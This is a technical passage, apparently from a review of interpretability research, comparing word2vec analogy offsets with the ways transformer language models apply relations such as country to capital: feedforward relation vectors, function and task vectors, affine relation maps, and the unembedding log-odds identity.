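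Merullo and colleagues have a different explanation for why the vector has no effect on many countries. They suspect that GPT-2 never learned a strong association between some rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. The lower failure rate for American states is consistent with this. Both explanations could be right, since a weak association would also leave the capital ranked too low for the vector to help.

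#### Six additions instead of one

In the Poland prompt, the output of a single layer was enough to change the top-ranked token. In the nonsense text, replacing one layer's FFN output moved the correct answer up the ranking, but usually not to the top. Any layer from 18 on worked about equally well. Merullo and colleagues infer that several late layers normally push the state in much the same direction, each by a small amount. If so, the relation corresponds to a series of similar updates, and $o_{19}$ is one of them.

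The procedure makes the vector's contribution hard to isolate, however, because it changes two things from the normal run used as the baseline. It removes the late FFN outputs and adds six copies of $o_{\text{city}}$. A separate experiment on capitalisation avoids this problem. Merullo and colleagues removed the top third of GPT-2 Medium's FFN layers, and accuracy dropped from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in place of the missing outputs raised accuracy to 29.5%. The last two runs lack the same layers, so the 25-point gain must come from the vector.

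Subtracting the capitalising vector reduced accuracy to 0%. On prompts that called for a lowercase answer, subtracting it lowered accuracy less than adding it did. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversed vector turns capitals into lowercase letters. A constant offset should be reversible in this way, because the offset from "brown" to "Brown" is the reverse of the one from "Brown" to "brown". The evidence is limited, because subtracting the vector still lowered accuracy on the lowercase prompts.

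#### Questions without an example

Merullo and colleagues also used the vector to improve answers to questions asked without a solved example. When GPT-2 Medium is asked for the capital of Poland this way, it starts a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw"). The lens nevertheless shows "Poland" as the leading token for five layers near the end, until "The" replaces it in the last layer. Replacing the FFN outputs of layers 19 to 23 with the vector raised the share of questions for which the model immediately gave the capital from 5.6% to 33.0%. For the past tense, the vector raised the share of correct answers by only about 4 points.

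The capitals result overstates how much the vector helps the model recall capitals. A model that begins its answer with "The" counts as wrong even if it would have named Warsaw five words later, so some of the gain must come from changing the form of the answer. An "answer with a capital city" vector should have this effect, but it is different from supplying a missing fact.

#### Split words and GPT-J

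Some failures come from the way GPT-2 divides words into tokens. It has one token for "purple", but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". The capitalising vector would have to move the state from "purple" to "Pur", a fragment that many other words share. Merullo and colleagues tested the vector on 100 words whose capitalised form is one token and 100 whose capitalised form is split, and it worked less well on the split words. Each unembedding belongs to a token, so a relation between words can have a clean vector only if the tokenizer leaves the words whole.

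In GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked about as well as in GPT-2 Medium, but the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had only weak positive effects. GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way. Another possible reason is that the best layers for the replacement differ from model to model, and Merullo and colleagues had selected them by hand for GPT-2 Medium. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-J also has separate input and output embedding matrices, but the models differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the weaker results to this.

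### Recalling a fact and copying it

If the late FFN layers supply remembered facts, a model should depend on them less when the answer is in the prompt. The right-hand column of the layer table shows a case where the answer is in the prompt, and Warsaw reaches the top rank there without Poland ever having held it. Merullo and colleagues tested the prediction by removing FFN layers from each network a few at a time, starting with the last.

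In the colour task, the prompts for the two conditions differ by one character. If the example answer is "Silver", the model has to produce "Brown", a token that isn't in the prompt. If the example answer is "silver", it can copy "brown" from the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues removed 24 FFN layers (39 billion parameters) from BLOOM, accuracy fell by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the other. The smaller models showed the same difference on both colours and capitals.

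These removals show that late FFN layers matter much more for recall than for copying. They are weaker evidence of what the layers do, because removing layers that stored every capital in a lookup table would also impair recall. Only the experiments that replace many outputs with one vector favour a shared vector over a table.

Merullo and colleagues guess that, during training, attention heads learn to copy the subject of a question to the last position, and later layers learn to convert it into the answer. They acknowledge that this may be only one of two routes. In the second, which other researchers described the same year, early layers gather facts about the country at the position of its name, and attention then carries the answer to the last position, which never has to represent Poland.

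### Relations that are not one-to-one

Static embedding offsets do badly on many relations that are not one-to-one, such as country and official language. Merullo and colleagues report that GPT-2 does not use the vector mechanism for such relations, and they present this as a parallel between static embeddings and GPT-2. They examined six further tasks.

| Task | Type, according to Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium's accuracy |
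|---|---|---|
| Person and nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% |
| Country and official language | Many-to-many | 71.2% |
| Animal and the kind of animal it is | Many-to-many | 30.4% |
| Noun and plural | One-to-one | 51.6% |
| Verb and third person singular | One-to-one | 22.4% |
| Adjective and its "un-" form | One-to-one | 12.0% |

The only evidence is the layer trace. For nationality, language and kinds of animals, the argument rarely came near the top in the middle layers, so the first stage of the pattern was missing. GPT-2 therefore doesn't seem to bring the country to the last position before giving the language. But Merullo and colleagues did not report inserting a vector from a question about Argentina's language, say, into a text about Austria, so we don't know whether a transferred vector would fail.

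GPT-2 also answered more than 70% of the questions about nationalities and languages correctly. It has some other way of recalling these facts, perhaps the second route described above. A word-embedding model has no alternative when the offset fails, so the two kinds of model are less alike here than their shared difficult relations suggest.

The one-to-one relations don't fit the parallel very well either. The appendix text says that all three show the pattern, but a caption there describes the results for noun plurals as "mostly negative" and suggests that the model uses the mechanism only some of the time. Yet plurals are among the relations on which static embeddings do best. GPT-2 gave the right plural for about half of the nouns, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the weak results for plurals. The "un-" forms did show the pattern, but GPT-2 got only 12% of them right, which makes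 them a poor example of successful recall.

### Repeats and later models

Merullo and colleagues released their results in 2023 and presented them at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. They studied models from 2019 to 2022, but tested the transfer of vectors between contexts only on the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Nobody appears to have repeated the transfer on a newer model in published work, though researchers have repeated the layer trace and tested related ideas.

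Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) come closest to a replication in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 Small on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", without a solved example. The country became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10, after the FFN had added its output. They also found two attention heads that carry the country's name to the last position. One of these heads already produces some capitals from the country's name, so the FFN layers aren't solely responsible for producing capitals in GPT-2 Small.

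Lv and colleagues also correct the description of the last stage. Merullo and colleagues had plotted ranks, in which the capital stays at the top. Lv and colleagues plotted probabilities and found that both the country and the capital dropped steeply in the last two layers, where the model shifts probability towards common words.

Merullo and colleagues did not publish cosine similarities between their vectors and the differences between embeddings in either GPT-2 or word2vec. They also did not report how similar the vectors from different countries' prompts are to one another. The word2vec comparison in their title is therefore based on the effect of adding the vector and on which relations show the pattern.

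Lv and colleagues came closer to measuring the direction. The output of the FFN at layer 10 had a cosine of only 0.048 with the country's unembedding and 0.034 with the capital's. When they applied the logit lens to this output alone, neither word had a noticeable probability, much as Geva and colleagues had found for complete FFN outputs. Lv and colleagues then projected the output onto the plane spanned by the two unembeddings. The projection had a cosine of 0.361 with the difference between the capital's and the country's unembeddings.

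The cosine was much higher, 0.946, for the constant term of a regression that predicts the FFN output from the outputs of the attention heads. In GPT-2 Large it was 0.821. A constant term that points from country to capital would be good evidence for a shared vector, but these cosines ignore everything outside the plane, which is most of the vector. High cosines are also more likely by chance in a plane, where a random vector has an average absolute cosine of 0.64 with any given line.

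In newer models, whether the argument appears before the answer in the layer trace can depend on the facts in question, even within one model and one type of question. *MicroLens* (2026) traces Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, on questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where Texas is the intermediate step and Austin is the answer. For American cities, the state tends to enter the lens's top five before the capital does. For cities elsewhere, the capital appears at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised the link between the two cities.

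Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse transfer, moving an entity between questions instead of a relation between entities. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, they replaced the entity in one question, recorded how the states changed halfway through the network, and added that change to a different question about the original entity. In small Qwen and Llama models, this reproduced a good part of the effect of actually replacing the entity, with 45% and 49% less error than predicting no change. However, the change that carried over was mainly a shift common to both questions. The part specific to the relation did not transfer reliably in the small models. This suggests that recall can't always be divided neatly into an entity and a function that acts on it.

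Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the parallelogram test on hidden states. They put each word after a short phrase such as "She travelled to", saved the state of Llama-2-7b at the word, and checked whether Beijing was the nearest word to Athens − Greece + China. This worked for 47% of the capital questions, and for 80% when they first multiplied the states by the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words. They searched only among the other words in the task, which is easier than searching a whole vocabulary. Still, a transformer's states can contain a consistent capital offset once one filters out information unrelated to meaning. The experiment doesn't involve FFN outputs, so it doesn't show whether any layer adds this offset during recall.

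Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, looked for vector arithmetic in six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They gave each model five solved examples and a question, and found the 30 directions along which its states vary most. Along each direction, they tried to predict the state at the answer from the states at the question word and at the separator between them. For capitals, the best three directions explained between 89% and 99% of the variation, and about 1% when they shuffled the answers. However, any feature shared by all the words in a prompt could produce such a fit, and choosing the best directions from many raises the percentages further. The regression also allows a separate multiplier for each direction, so even a perfect fit would not distinguish adding a constant vector from applying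 a linear map that stretches the state.

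## Fixed offset, linear map or trigger: the form of a relation inside a transformer

A word2vec offset can only be a constant vector, so the comparison depends on whether a transformer applies a relation by adding a constant vector or by using a linear map. A transformer may also add a constant vector that only triggers later layers to convert one term of the relation into the other.

Let $s$ be the state that represents an entity and $o$ the state that the unembedding decodes as the answer. The three forms are:

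- A translation, $o = s + b$, with the same vector $b$ for every entity.
- An affine map, $o = Ws + b$, where a matrix $W$ rotates, stretches or discards parts of $s$ and $b$ then shifts the result. If $b$ is zero, the map is linear. If $W$ changes nothing, the map is a translation.
- A trigger, $o = G(s + v)$, where $G$ stands for all the later layers and $v$ is a constant vector that makes them carry out the relation. $G$ may be as irregular as a lookup table.

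Fixed offsets and triggers look alike in experiments, because in both cases adding one constant vector to a state changes the answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what the later layers do with the vector.

### Function vectors

Language models can often infer a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given a list of words, each followed by its opposite, a model will usually complete the list with the opposite of the last word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the state that represents the task. They concentrated on attention heads, because only attention moves information between positions. They selected the heads in four steps:

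1. For every head and every task, they averaged the head's output at the last position over prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. They wrote prompts whose examples pair each word with a random answer, so that the model can't infer the task from them.
3. They ran the model on these prompts, replaced one head's output with its average for the task, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
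4. They averaged the rise over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages.

In GPT-J, the function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of 10 selected heads, out of 448, on that task. The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ. Most of them are in the early and middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Each has only a small effect alone, since the largest average rise in probability from a single head was about 0.05.

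Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the state at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Examples with random answers | Random answers, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
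| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The percentages count only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so the vector restores 57.5% of that ability. Choosing the heads matters, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% without examples when Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole state. The vectors also work in ordinary prose. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and in 67.7% with it.

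Function vectors sometimes follow a parallelogram rule too. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first item. They added the vectors for "last item" and "capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "first item", which should give a vector for "capital of the last item". In GPT-J, the composed vector got 60% of the questions right, against 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task. It failed for French translation (6% against 16%), and in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 it did worse than the direct vector on capitals too (37% against 73%). The arithmetic has the same form as king − man + woman, but its terms are tasks, so it is not evidence that countries and capitals themselves form parallelograms.

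### The loss of effect in late layers

Todd and colleagues also varied the layer at which they added the vector. Accuracy improved most when they added it in the early and middle layers, and the gain dropped sharply, to nearly zero, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers. If those layers only passed the vector along, the final state would contain the same extra $v$ wherever the researchers added it, and accuracy would not depend on the layer.

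Unlike function vectors, the feedforward relation vectors in GPT-2 work when Merullo and colleagues insert them late, and Todd and colleagues accept that they "more closely resemble semantic vector offsets of word embeddings". The capital overtakes the country about two-thirds of the way through GPT-2, roughly where function vectors stop working in other models. Neither group tested this, but the two findings would fit together if the function vector determined which conversion the late feedforward layers make and the relation vector were the conversion itself.

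Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, suggest another reason for the late loss. They compared function vectors with task vectors. A task vector is the whole state at the last position of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the state in the new prompt instead of being added to it. In GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B, task vectors tended to work better than function vectors in late layers. They propose that an added vector can't correct what earlier layers have already computed, while a replacement overwrites it. This explanation doesn't support the translation account, because if a vector has to be added before certain layers run, its effect depends on those layers.

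The drop shows that later layers transform the vector, but not that they do so nonlinearly. If those layers multiplied the state by a matrix $A$, a vector $v$ added before them would reach the end as $Av$, while the same vector added after them would reach it as $v$. Accuracy could then fall with depth even though every step is linear.

### Antonyms and other cycles

Todd and colleagues' results on antonyms are evidence against a fixed offset. Antonymy is symmetric, so an exact offset $v$ would have to satisfy both hot + $v$ = cold and cold + $v$ = hot, which is possible only if $v = 0$. Yet adding one antonym vector makes GPT-J produce opposites.

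This argument is weaker than it looks, because a language model only has to score "cold" higher than every other token to predict it. A constant vector might produce the right answer for both words without satisfying either equation.

A linear readout closes the gap. Let $h_{\text{hot}}$ and $h_{\text{cold}}$ be the states at the last position of two prompts that differ only in the word. Suppose that the logit lens first reads each state as its own word:

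$$u_{\text{hot}} \cdot h_{\text{hot}} > u_{\text{cold}} \cdot h_{\text{hot}}, \qquad u_{\text{cold}} \cdot h_{\text{cold}} > u_{\text{hot}} \cdot h_{\text{cold}}$$

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms gives

$$(u_{\text{hot}} - u_{\text{cold}}) \cdot (h_{\text{hot}} - h_{\text{cold}}) > 0$$

Now add $v$ to both states, and suppose that the lens then reads each one as the opposite word. Both inequalities flip, so the same product, computed with the new states, must be negative. But $(h_{\text{hot}} + v) - (h_{\text{cold}} + v) = h_{\text{hot}} - h_{\text{cold}}$, so the product is unchanged and must still be positive. This is a contradiction, so no single $v$ can make both words read as their opposites.

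The same contradiction follows if the later layers apply any affine map, because the difference between the two final states still doesn't depend on $v$. A constant vector can therefore swap hot and cold only if nonlinear layers come after it.

The argument is exact when the final normalisation only rescales the state, as in the Llama models, because rescaling doesn't change which of two tokens scores higher. It is not quite exact for GPT-2 and GPT-J, which also add a fixed vector after rescaling. In these models, $v$ may change the lengths of the two states by different amounts, and so change how much the fixed vector affects the scores.

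The other condition is that each state decodes to its own word before $v$ is added. If the state for "hot" already ranked "cold" above "hot", and the state for "cold" did the reverse, $v$ would only have to rank the opposite above the other candidates. The parallelogram test creates this situation artificially by excluding the question word as an answer, so the same offset can return "cold" for "hot" and "hot" for "cold". When Contessi and colleagues allowed the question word, accuracy on opposites fell.

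The argument extends to cycles of any length. Let each word $w_i$ lead to $w_{i+1}$, with the last leading back to the first, and write $S_{i,j}$ for the score of word $j$ in the state for word $i$. If each state first reads as its own word, then $S_{i,i} > S_{i,i+1}$. Adding $v$ raises the score of word $j$ by $c_j = u_j \cdot v$ in every state. For the next word to win, we need

$$S_{i,i+1} + c_{i+1} > S_{i,i} + c_i$$

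When we sum over the whole cycle, every $c$ appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves the sum of the $S_{i,i+1}$ greater than the sum of the $S_{i,i}$, which contradicts the starting point.

Todd and colleagues tested two cyclic tasks, giving the next item and giving the previous item, on days, months and letters mixed with numbers. Without examples, GPT-J usually repeats the question word. With the next-item vector, it continued "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". With the previous-item vector, it gave "Saturday", "November" and "y". A fixed step forward along a line would run off the end at these items. The results don't quite rule out a fixed step for the week as a whole, because that would require scores for all seven days, and GPT-J already answers "Tuesday" for "Monday" without any vector.

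#### How a constant vector can cause a swap

Two units of a feedforward layer are enough to swap two words. Let the state have two coordinates, $x$ and $t$. The first is 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold", and the second is normally 0. Let $f$ replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers alone. The feedforward layer adds the following to $x$:

$$-2f(x + t - 1) + 2f(-x + t - 1)$$

When $t = 0$, both terms are zero for either word, so the layer changes nothing. Adding the vector $v = (0, 1)$ sets $t$ to 1. The layer then adds $-2x$, which turns $x = 1$ into −1 and $x = -1$ into 1. The vector $v$ has no component along the direction that separates the two words, so the logit lens would show neither "hot" nor "cold" in it. Adding $v$ after this layer also has no effect.

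#### Capitals

Results for capitals support the same conclusion. If later layers only passed the vector on or transformed it linearly, it would change each token's score by the same amount in every prompt, apart from the rescaling at the end, so the gap between any two tokens' gains would also stay the same. Todd and colleagues list the tokens whose log probability rose most when they added the capital-city vector. For South Africa, the first token of "Pretoria" gained 4.7 and "London" gained 1.3. For Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9 and "London" gained 2.2.

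If the change were constant, Pretoria's gain would stay 3.4 above London's, so Pretoria would have gained about 5.6 in the Syria prompt and led the list. It is not among the five tokens with the largest gains there. The function vector therefore promotes Pretoria mainly when the question is about South Africa, whereas the unembedding of a fixed offset promotes the same words every time. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens fails to decode them into words.

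### Many-to-one relations

Many-to-one relations, such as country to official language, also rule out exact offsets, but they differ from antonyms if we require only that the top token be correct. The same token ranks first throughout a region of possible states, so adding one vector can move the states for several countries into that region without changing the distances between them.

Suppose that the states are those in the table, that each country's unembedding equals its state, and that the unembeddings of "German" and "Spanish" are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). At the start, every country's own name scores 2 and its language scores 1. Adding the vector (0, 0, 2) to each state gives these scores:

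| Country | State before | Own name | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Germany | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mexico | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Spain | (−1, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One constant vector gives all four countries the right language. Austria and Germany are still two units apart afterwards, so the parallelograms are not exact. The vector raises both languages equally, and the choice between them depends on the first coordinate, which was already in the state. The same method can work with many countries per language if the states already separate German-speaking countries from Spanish-speaking ones.

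A constant vector could have given the right top token for official languages and nationalities, so geometry alone can't explain why Merullo and colleagues did not see the feedforward pattern for these relations in GPT-2. The reason must be how GPT-2 learned to recall these facts.

### Affine relation maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest study of the form of relations, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They took $s$ from a middle layer at the last token of the entity's name and $o$ from the last layer at the position where the model predicts the answer. They then tested how closely an affine map can approximate $o = F(s)$, where $F$ is the complicated function that covers everything in between, including the attention that moves information from one position to the other.

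$W$ is the Jacobian of $F$, averaged over eight example entities. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$. The offset $b$ is the average of $F(s) - Ws$ over the same examples. The resulting map requires no training and gives a linear approximation of $F$ near the examples, as a tangent does for a curve.

The tangent was too flat, which Hernandez and colleagues attributed to the network's normalisation steps. They corrected for this by multiplying $W$ by a constant $\beta$, set to 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over the relations, the map's top token matched GPT-J's for 43% of new entities with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$. With $\beta = 0$, the map returns the same $b$ for every entity, but it still matched GPT-J 17% of the time because some relations have few possible answers.

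Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, keeping only facts that the model gets right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map agreed with the model on most entities. Agreement was 84% to 87% for capitals, depending on the wording of the question, although that set has only 24 countries. It was 41% to 46% for people's occupations. For company chief executives, no method exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. They note that the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest that there are too many of these names for a single layer to represent linearly.

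Hernandez and colleagues also compared the affine map with simpler ones. One, motivated by word-embedding arithmetic and the work of Merullo and colleagues, was a translation, $s + b$, with $b$ equal to the average of $o - s$ over the examples. Another decoded $s$ directly with the unembedding. Both agreed with the model less often than the affine map did across all types of relation, and they conclude that the matrix and the offset are both necessary.

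This counts against a translation from the entity's state to the answer, but it is little evidence against the step that Merullo and colleagues described, in which attention copies the country to the last position and a feedforward layer then adds the relation vector there. If the copying is a matrix $C$ and the vector is $r$, the output is $o = Cs + r$. An affine map fits this exactly, but a translation from $s$ to $o$ fails because it leaves out the copying. Affine maps can therefore succeed even if the relation is a constant vector. To tell whether it is, one has to know whether the relation is in the affine map's matrix $W$ or its offset $b$.

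Hernandez and colleagues also used the map in reverse. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they computed the change in $s$ that should produce the other answer:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The edits used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W$. With the best layer and the best approximation chosen for each relation, they changed the top answer as intended in 81% of cases on average. The edits show that $W$ describes how the model distinguishes between entities, but they don't test the offset $b$, because it cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other.

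The map extracts information that is already in the entity's state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained the same false statement twice, such as that Oslo is the capital of England, before asking for the fact. GPT-J answered correctly 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the last mention of the entity, produced the right answer 54% of the time.

Agreement between the map and the model also depends on the layer from which they took $s$. For the sport that an athlete plays, agreement was good from layer 7 to layer 17 and then fell sharply. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer directly followed the athlete's name, agreement kept improving in later layers. They suggest that late layers discard information about the current word in favour of predicting the next one.

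### The matrix without the offset

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, wrote prompts for the relations in BATS, the word-embedding test set, and computed the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ in the same way. They compared the full map with the matrix alone, $Ws$, and with purely additive versions. The table shows how often each map gave GPT-J's own answer.

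| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and offset |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms (14 relations) | 90% | 95% |
| All others | 40% | 61% |

For word forms such as plurals, the offset adds almost nothing, and the additive versions failed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention copies the word and a constant vector then makes it plural. If that were so, $Ws$ would decode to "dog", and only adding the offset would give "dogs". Xia and Kalita found that the matrix alone tends to produce the full form, not the bare stem, so the matrix itself changes the form.

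Versions that add the offset did better on relations where the matrix alone did badly. Across several languages in Llama-7b, the matrix alone matched the model on 19% of questions about the colours of things, the state plus the offset on 45%, and the full map on 70%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone reached 56% and the full map 68%.

Word embeddings show nearly the reverse pattern, with offsets that are most regular for inflection and do poorly at linking things to their colours. A relation can therefore behave like an offset in word2vec but like a matrix in a transformer, and one with a poor offset in word2vec can have a useful additive part in a transformer.

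I would not read too much into the colours, because there are few colour words and an offset that favours common ones will often be right without any relation between the thing and its colour. Xia and Kalita also did not test whether changing the state along these maps changes the model's answers, and they left out gradable antonyms and comparatives because of a preprocessing problem. Their results concern the whole path from the entity's name to the answer, so they don't contradict the capitalising vector that Merullo and colleagues transferred at the last position. The part of that path that looks like a matrix overall could consist of several small additions, each depending on the word.

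### What a single task vector cannot express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one worked example that blends all the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention that learn to solve regression problems. Given one example $(x', y')$, such a model predicts $y'(x' \cdot x)$ for a new input $x$, up to a constant factor. The map from $x$ to the prediction is a matrix of rank one, meaning that every output is a multiple of $y'$.

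From this they derive that a rank-one matrix can take $x$ to $y$ and also take $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of the matrix, so they lie on the same line, and $y = \lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $\lambda^2$ and must return $x$, so $\lambda$ is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B by mixing each task with its reverse, so that "a" leads to "A" but "B" leads to "b". The table gives accuracy with a task vector for each direction and for the mixture, and accuracy on the mixture with ten examples instead of a task vector.

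| Task | One direction | Reverse | Mixture, task vector | Mixture, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

On the letters, the task vector usually led to the right letter, but in the wrong case about half the time. Antonyms were the exception, with the task vector scoring 73% and the examples 83%. Dong and colleagues explain this as the case $y = -x$, in which a word and its antonym point in opposite directions. Antonyms therefore rule out a translation but not a linear map, since multiplying by −1 is linear. The argument about hot and cold still holds, because it concerns adding a constant to a model that otherwise repeats the word. An added constant can't turn multiplication by 1 into multiplication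 by −1 unless it interacts with the state.

The task vector does fail on mixed tasks, but the rank-one explanation would also predict failure on tasks where the vector works. A rank-one map sends every input to the same line, so it could not translate "hello" and "cat" into two unrelated French words, yet the task vector handled 84% of translations into French. Llama must be drawing on word pairs it learned in training, with the vector indicating which kind of pair is wanted. On that view, the mixture fails because the vector doesn't specify the direction clearly enough. Both explanations predict failure on the mixed tasks.

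Some tasks are also hard to capture in a vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that vectors worked well for finding the negating word in a sentence, scoring up to about 90% in GPT-J. For finding the part of the sentence that the negation affects, function and task vectors scored between 0% and 50%, even though the count included only sentences that the models handled correctly when given examples.

One way around the limits is to compute the added vector from the state of the new prompt, as *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) does. A small nonlinear network worked better than a linear map of that state, raising accuracy to 77.74%. But because the vector now varies with the input, adding it is no longer a translation.

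Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a precise definition of a task vector. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of loaded dice, where each sequence comes from one of several hidden tasks. The task vector is the average state for a task minus the average over all tasks, once the model has seen a long sequence. When certain conditions hold, the state is close to a sum:

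$$h \approx \mu + \theta_{\text{task}} + \nu_{\text{token}}$$

The three terms stand for the overall average, the task and the current token. The formula resembles word-embedding arithmetic, but it describes the state before the model computes the answer. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks can turn such a state into the right prediction by looking up the output for each combination of task and token and mixing the results. The answer can therefore be any function of task and token, even though the state is a sum.

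Yan and colleagues also prove a limit for tasks not seen in training, which applies to models whose predictions change smoothly with their state. If the predictions for new tasks vary in many more independent ways than the learned task vectors span, an accurate model can't keep its states close to the space of those vectors. In the experiments, the states for new tasks moved into a nearly perpendicular space. A mixture of known task vectors therefore can't represent every new task. For sequences with brackets that must balance over long distances, the conditions failed and Yan and colleagues could not define task vectors.

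## What the unembedding matrix explains

A relation inside a transformer affects the answer only through the unembedding, which uses inner products to turn the final state into token scores. Word2vec also ends in an inner product between two learned vectors. If static offsets and feedforward relation vectors have a common origin, it is most likely in this last step. The algebra is almost the same in both systems, but we can conclude less from it about the relation vector than one might hope.

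### What an offset encodes in word2vec

Negative sampling is one of word2vec's substitutes for the full softmax. Whenever a word $w$ occurs near a context word $c$, the program draws $k$ words at random and pairs them with $w$. The model learns to tell the real pair from the random ones. It uses $\sigma(v_w \cdot v'_c)$ as the probability that a pair is real, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

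Real pairs of $w$ and $c$ turn up in proportion to $p(w,c)$. If the random words follow the general word frequencies, fake pairs turn up in proportion to $k\,p(w)\,p(c)$. A model that could set every score separately would do best by matching the share of real pairs:

$$\sigma(v_w \cdot v'_c) = \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w,c) + k\,p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Solving for the inner product gives

$$v_w \cdot v'_c = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} - \log k$$

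The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance and positive if they do so more often. Levy and Goldberg published this identity in 2014, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, built a theory of analogies on it.

Subtracting the vector for Poland from the one for Warsaw cancels $\log k$ and leaves the same log ratio of context probabilities as the full softmax, without the added constant. Bayes' rule turns the ratio around:

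$$v'_c \cdot (v_{\text{Warsaw}} - v_{\text{Poland}}) = \log \frac{p(\text{Warsaw} \mid c)}{p(\text{Poland} \mid c)} - \log \frac{p(\text{Warsaw})}{p(\text{Poland})}$$

The offset therefore records how far each context word shifts the odds of Warsaw against Poland away from their usual value.

### The same difference in a language model

In a language model, let $h(x)$ be the final state after a prefix $x$. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the softmax denominator, which leaves

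$$\log \frac{P(\text{Warsaw} \mid x)}{P(\text{Poland} \mid x)} = (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}) \cdot h(x)$$

This is the log-odds of the two tokens, and it has nearly the same form as word2vec's.

| | Word2vec with negative sampling | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between | Two word vectors | Two unembeddings |
| Multiplied by | The stored vector of one context word | The computed state for a whole prefix |
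| Result | Log-odds of the two words given the context word, minus their overall log-odds | Log-odds of the two tokens as the next token |
| Accuracy | Approximate | Exact for the model's own predictions |

The identity for language models is exact because it only restates the softmax. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so we can't learn anything about capitals from it unless we know something about the vectors.

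Word2vec also removes the overall frequency of the two words, which a language model has to keep. The ratio of Poland's frequency to Warsaw's may differ from the ratio of China's to Beijing's, and differences between unembeddings have to reflect this as well as the relation. Word2vec also treats a context word the same way whether it comes before or after the target, while a language model's prefix is ordered and can be any length.

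### When parallelograms follow

The GloVe paper conjectured in 2014 that an analogy holds in the vectors when the ratios of context probabilities match. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for word2vec with negative sampling, assuming that the vectors reproduce the PMI values exactly and that the context vectors span the whole space. If the ratio $p(c \mid \text{Warsaw})/p(c \mid \text{Poland})$ equals $p(c \mid \text{Beijing})/p(c \mid \text{China})$ for every $c$, then every context vector has the same inner product with both offsets. The difference between the offsets is then perpendicular to every vector in the space, so it is zero. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

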